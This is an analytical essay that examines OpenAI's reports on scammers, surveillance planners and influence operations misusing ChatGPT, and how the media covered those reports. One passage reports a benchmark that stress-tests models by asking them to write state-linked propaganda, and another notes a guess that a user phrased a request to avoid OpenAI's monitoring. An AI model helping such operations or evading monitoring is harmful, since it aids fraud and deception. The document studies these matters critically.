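Networks likely based in Cambodia and Nigeria posed as investment firms and steered people toward fictitious trading platforms. The Nigerian operation asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy Latin Americans through social media ads and had it check draft ads against a platform's published rules. One Cambodian network sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's, inviting people to join WhatsApp groups. Newcomers found about half a dozen people discussing investments, one playing an expert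 and the others playing investors with different levels of confidence. The network had written the whole conversation in Chinese and had ChatGPT translate it in a single block. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages blaming the bans on false complaints by a competitor.

The Myanmar scam center also used ChatGPT to draft internal announcements and manage accounts. Some of its users asked what punishment people faced for running online scams. A later case suggests that such requests may not all come from willing criminals. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a Cambodian network whose users recorded workers' debts and fines, and whose conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but criminal groups in the region are known to force trafficked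 workers to run scams.

### Three scam checks for every scam

In October OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers were using it to commit them. It did not explain how it reached this figure. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* attributes the estimate to Jack Stubbs, one of the company's investigators, and puts the number of messages from "scam checks" at about 15 million a month. It gives no corresponding number for scammers.

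It is also unclear what OpenAI counted. *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* compares people protecting themselves to attempts by scammers, while OpenAI's *Event Recap* compares "scam-detection interactions" to attempts. Another OpenAI event summary compares interactions on both sides. The unit matters because a scammer might translate hundreds of messages in a day, while a worried user might ask only one question. If the estimate compares numbers of messages, it implies at least five million scam messages a month.

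OpenAI can only count the scammers it recognizes. Most of their requests are ordinary translations, so it probably misses some, and every scammer it misses makes the ratio of scam checks to scams look better. OpenAI also does not disclose how it identifies a scam check or how often ChatGPT gives the wrong answer. The October report states that the model helped people correctly identify every scam operation the report describes, but this means only that the model succeeded at least once for each operation.

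Even an exact count would not measure harm. A scammer can send one generated text message to thousands of phones, while many users probably check messages they would have ignored. But a single check might protect someone's retirement savings. To find out whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists, OpenAI would need to estimate the losses on each side. The company also had a reason to publicize a favorable figure. OpenAI's *Partnering with AARP to help keep older adults safe online* (2025) announced a program with AARP, an American organization for older people. The program began on 26 September 2025 and included teaching older adults to spot scams with ChatGPT.

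### New tools for existing methods

OpenAI's broadest finding in October was that the people it banned had mostly added AI to their existing methods. The cases support this, since fake followers, paid articles and romance scams are all older than ChatGPT, and the operators mainly used it to write and translate faster. Stubbs called the change in scams "an evolution rather than a revolution" in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*.

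*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for the finding on influence operations. Interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants, showed that AI was useful mainly for communicating across languages and formats and for evading detection, and that deception was not the main reason for using it. However, the interviews took place between December 2023 and June 2024, when the models were much weaker. OpenAI's evidence may also be skewed toward familiar methods, because its investigators identify operations partly by their resemblance to earlier ones.

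Greater efficiency can still widen the range of possible victims. A scammer who speaks only Chinese can now hold a long, intimate conversation with a doctor in Japan. In February 2026 OpenAI described a Cambodian network that had automated part of the conversation. Its advertisements for a fake dating service sent Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which directed them to Telegram. There, people using ChatGPT worked alongside further automation to get them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI could not verify the number.

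## How OpenAI framed the cases and how outsiders judged them

OpenAI opened both reports with a policy statement. In each, it says that AI should benefit as many people as possible, and that this requires "common-sense rules" against actual harms and building "democratic AI". OpenAI says this work includes stopping authoritarian governments from using AI to control their citizens or coerce other countries.

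### From the Economic Blueprint to the AI Action Plan

In February OpenAI tied this statement to its Economic Blueprint, the policy proposals it had published a month earlier. It presented its threat reports as support for the US and allied governments, among others, and hoped the Chinese cases would help them prepare for how China might use AI against them. It added that investigative tools built on its own models help protect democratic AI, which is an argument for OpenAI's products as well as its policies.

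By June 2025 OpenAI was citing its March submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for the US AI Action Plan instead of the Blueprint. In October OpenAI kept that reference and added a definition of democratic AI as AI shaped by the democratic principles "America has always stood for". It also gave China its own chapter, as "the example" of authoritarian-linked abuse, and repeated the policy statement there. A Russian influence operation and another Chinese operation stayed in separate chapters, although both would have fitted under the same title.

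OpenAI didn't need this argument about democracy to ban the accounts or publish the cases, because its rules already prohibited the conduct. The cases show that a few people, some of them probably connected to the Chinese government, asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance proposals, but they don't show which rules would be sensible. For example, "Peer Review" could be cited in favor of restricting open-weight models, because the tool apparently ran on Llama, or against it, because the operators had Chinese alternatives.

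In the China chapter, OpenAI wrote that China was making "real progress" with an autocratic version of AI. It cited its own policy writing from June for this claim, not the banned accounts. Readers could easily mistake this policy argument for a finding, and The Washington Times (2025) put the phrase in the second paragraph of its article, next to the bans.

OpenAI also said, more practically, that it publishes so other companies and researchers can act on its findings. In one February case, suspected North Korean hackers who were debugging code revealed web addresses of malicious programs that security vendors apparently didn't know about. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several vendors now detect the programs. That benefit came from sharing technical data and didn't require a public report. A better argument for publication is that a report from Anthropic,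 a rival AI company, allowed OpenAI to connect an influence operation Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to one OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

### How the caveats fared in the coverage

In February OpenAI warned that it could not verify the descriptions of Qianyue or see whether anyone had deployed it. The coverage was often more definite. Metz (2025) wrote in the *New York Times* article *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* that OpenAI had evidence that a Chinese security operation "had built" such a tool. A human rights website that posted an extract dropped the headline's word "evidence" and announced that OpenAI had uncovered the tool itself.

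In *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*, Nover mistook "Peer Review", OpenAI's name for the group of accounts, for the name of the tool. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 939* repeats the mistake by listing "Peer Review" among the AI systems involved. Its title also describes real-time monitoring as something that happened, and an automatic classification places the harm after deployment. The editors marked the claims as alleged, but a researcher who counts entries in the database will still count this one as a working surveillance system, though nobody has publicly shown that the tool worked. eWeek's headline described surveillance tools "using ChatGPT", though ChatGPT had only helped with the code and the sales text. OpenAI's web version of the case, *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), has the subtitle "AI-assisted surveillance planning", which fits the evidence better than any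 of these descriptions.

Coverage of the October report was mixed. The Washington Times wrote that "the Chinese" had ordered ChatGPT to develop software for tracking Uyghurs' travel, then explained in the next sentence that the user had asked only for a proposal. It guessed that the user did this to avoid triggering OpenAI's monitoring, a motive OpenAI never suggested. In CNN's *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals*, Lyngaas and Sciutto used "operatives" for people OpenAI had described as "apparently linked" to government entities, but they also reported that the tasks were often "relatively mundane", such as crunching data or polishing language. CyberScoop led with OpenAI's finding that attackers wanted efficiency, and noted where the company had declined to make a formal attribution.

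OpenAI shared responsibility with journalists for the lost caveats. Its October summary called the Chinese cases "a rare snapshot into the broader world of authoritarian abuses of AI", which CNN quoted. The phrase "limited snapshot" comes 19 pages later. Nimmo also told CNN there was "a push" within China to get better at using AI for large-scale surveillance. He may well be right, but a handful of individual users isn't enough evidence to establish it.

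OpenAI later dropped one of its own caveats. In October 2025 it attributed the Uyghur travel proposal to one user who was "likely connected to a government entity". In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "Chinese government entities" had asked for the proposal, but it cited no new evidence that the connection was certain or that more than one entity was involved.

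### The embassy's reply and a question about American use

Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese Embassy in Washington, told CNN that China opposed "groundless attacks and slanders". Liu also described China's system of AI governance as balancing development and security, with laws on algorithms, generative AI and data security. The remarks CNN quoted did not address any particular account or proposal. OpenAI had published so little about the accounts that the embassy could hardly have rebutted the claims about each one.

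CNN also asked OpenAI whether it knew of US military or intelligence agencies using ChatGPT for hacking operations. The company didn't answer directly but referred CNN to its policy of using AI in support of democracy. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber unit, has been more open about its general intentions. In a summary of its AI roadmap, the command promises to "accelerate adoption", and former officials told CNN it was still exploring offensive uses, such as building ways to exploit flaws in software used by foreign targets.

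This exposes a limit of the threat reports, though it doesn't establish that any American agency has hacked anyone with ChatGPT's help. The reports cover only users who broke OpenAI's rules, so if OpenAI allowed an American agency to do something for which it would ban a Chinese one, the American use would not appear. OpenAI attributed none of the cases in the two 2025 reports to a Western government, and readers can't tell whether it found no such misuse, permitted the activity or left it out. Its definition of democratic AI helps little, because it appeals to American principles without specifying what OpenAI would refuse to do for the American government.

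### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's investigators probably weren't trying only to alarm readers. Four put their names on the February report and seven on the October one. They stated many of the gaps in their evidence, found that most of the influence operations had little impact, and corrected their own rating of "Stop News".

The best independent support comes from a hacking case in the October report. OpenAI banned Chinese-language accounts used to write phishing emails and debug malware. The targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. Two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already described what appeared to be the same hackers, under the names UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388. According to OpenAI, at least one of the ChatGPT accounts was registered with an email address reportedly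 also used for phishing. Details of the code overlapped with malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick.

A shared email address is much stronger evidence than a shared language or time zone, since two unrelated groups are unlikely to use the same one. It connects the activity OpenAI saw inside ChatGPT with attacks that other companies saw from the targets' side. OpenAI didn't print the address in its report, so readers have to trust the companies, but each company can check the others. In another October case, OpenAI found that "Nine—emdash Line" had shared videos that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, had already identified in an earlier operation.

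OpenAI offered no similar match with outside research for the Uyghur proposal or the social media "probe". The argument about authoritarian surveillance therefore relies mostly on cases with weaker outside support. The overlap with Proofpoint and Volexity is a reason to trust the investigators' competence, but it can't confirm what a different user meant to do with a proposal.

OpenAI acknowledged that it based its China chapter on "a selection of our disruptions". It did not explain how it chose them or how many it left out, so the five published cases could be most of what it found or a tiny fraction. In its 2025 index of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, credited OpenAI with regular and detailed misuse reports, including figures for banned accounts. That is generous, since the two 2025 reports rarely give such figures.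 The institute noted that Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and of appeals it processes, and found no framework for reporting serious incidents at either company.

OpenAI also withholds nearly all the prompts. It has plausible reasons, since the full text could expose victims' messages or teach other operators what to avoid. But without the prompts, an outsider can't judge whether OpenAI based "likely connected to a government entity" on one ambiguous phrase or on months of official paperwork.

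Commercial interest is another reason to read the reports with care. The research firm Forrester wrote of such reports, "It is marketing", in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*. Lack of trust discourages businesses from adopting AI, and a report that shows a company catching criminals can reassure them. Even the modest finding that hackers gained no new capabilities benefits the company that makes the model. Forrester still argued against dismissing the reports, because only the model providers can see this activity. Nover expected dependence on them to grow as the US government cut its own work on AI safety and national security.

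Researchers already rely on these reports. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) drew on publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to describe how attackers misuse models, and concluded that attackers mostly use them to speed up existing work. Agreement among three rivals lends this conclusion some support, but all three are describing their own customers and have similar reasons to be reassuring.

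Tests that don't depend on the companies' choice of cases can fill part of the gap. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models by asking them to write social media posts promoting claims spread by outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, excluding claims that a fact-check had found true. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol restated the claim at full strength in 44.5% of its responses, though it never made one worse. Across all 17 models, the rate ranged from 9% to about 91%. OpenAI's threat reports contain no such figure, so a reader who knows only that the company catches propagandists may overestimate how often its models refuse them. But the researchers tested isolated requests, while OpenAI looks for patterns across an account's history, so the results can't show how many real operations would escape a ban.

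### The data-center report as a test

The June 2026 report is a good test of whether OpenAI's interests distort its findings. OpenAI needs data centers to train and run its models, and many Americans don't want one nearby. OpenAI said the Chinese contractor's team behind "Data Center Bandwagon" posed as Americans and posted comics blaming data centers for rising electricity prices. The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign attacked American trade and technology policy.

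OpenAI published its findings at a convenient time for the industry. Five days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported pro-AI groups' complaints about bots driven by China, and critics' reply that the industry was using China as a bogeyman. On the day OpenAI published, Senator Tom Cotton asked the acting attorney general to investigate Chinese influence on public opinion, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the findings echoed recent rhetoric from others in the tech industry.

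OpenAI wrote that neither campaign appeared to have gained much authentic engagement, and it put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo told reporters that the operation had not created the data center debate, which "existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026).

Outside researchers came to similar conclusions. Dina Sadek, an analyst at the social media research company Graphika, told WIRED that domestic actors were leading the online conversation against data centers. Graphika had seen no organized foreign campaign, with two possible exceptions: a network of AI-generated personas that occasionally mentioned US tech companies, and a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, that may exist only to make money. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign influence campaigns,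 said "We haven't found much" in WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Polls put local opposition between 32%, in a Harvard/MIT survey cited by Axios, and 71%, in a Heatmap survey cited in Masley's *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026). Even 32% is far more people than a few ignored accounts on X could have persuaded.

OpenAI's interests are easier to see in what it chose to emphasize. It argued that the campaigns mattered because they tested messages against AI infrastructure, which it called a foundation of American technological leadership. It also presented itself as a target, writing that a group of X accounts had falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised. It compared this to Chinese campaigns in 2022 against Western rare-earth companies, which ASPI and the security firm Mandiant had documented.

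The comparison is less certain than the finding of low engagement. None of the accounts making the data claims appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI connected them to "Tech and Tariffs" mainly because they reposted that group's accounts and because members of both groups quoted the same tweet within hours. That is reasonable evidence of coordination, and OpenAI called the link only likely. Its argument about motive relies heavily on the timing of the posts, which followed new US tariffs and a Communist Party meeting that made AI a higher priority.

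The low rating didn't prevent alarming headlines either. Hawkins (2026), in *Fake Chinese Accounts Are Reportedly Poisoning Americans' Stance On Data Centers*, credited the accounts with an effect that OpenAI had found no sign of. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, warned that dissent becomes easier to dismiss once someone ties it to foreign influence. He mainly criticized an analysis by another company, Alethea, which had grouped fabricated material with foreign outlets' use of accurate American journalism. OpenAI's case is stronger because the operators in it lied about who they were, even when they linked to genuine news stories. But an accurate report can also cause the harm Richards describes if readers remember that China was involved and forget that almost nobody saw the posts.
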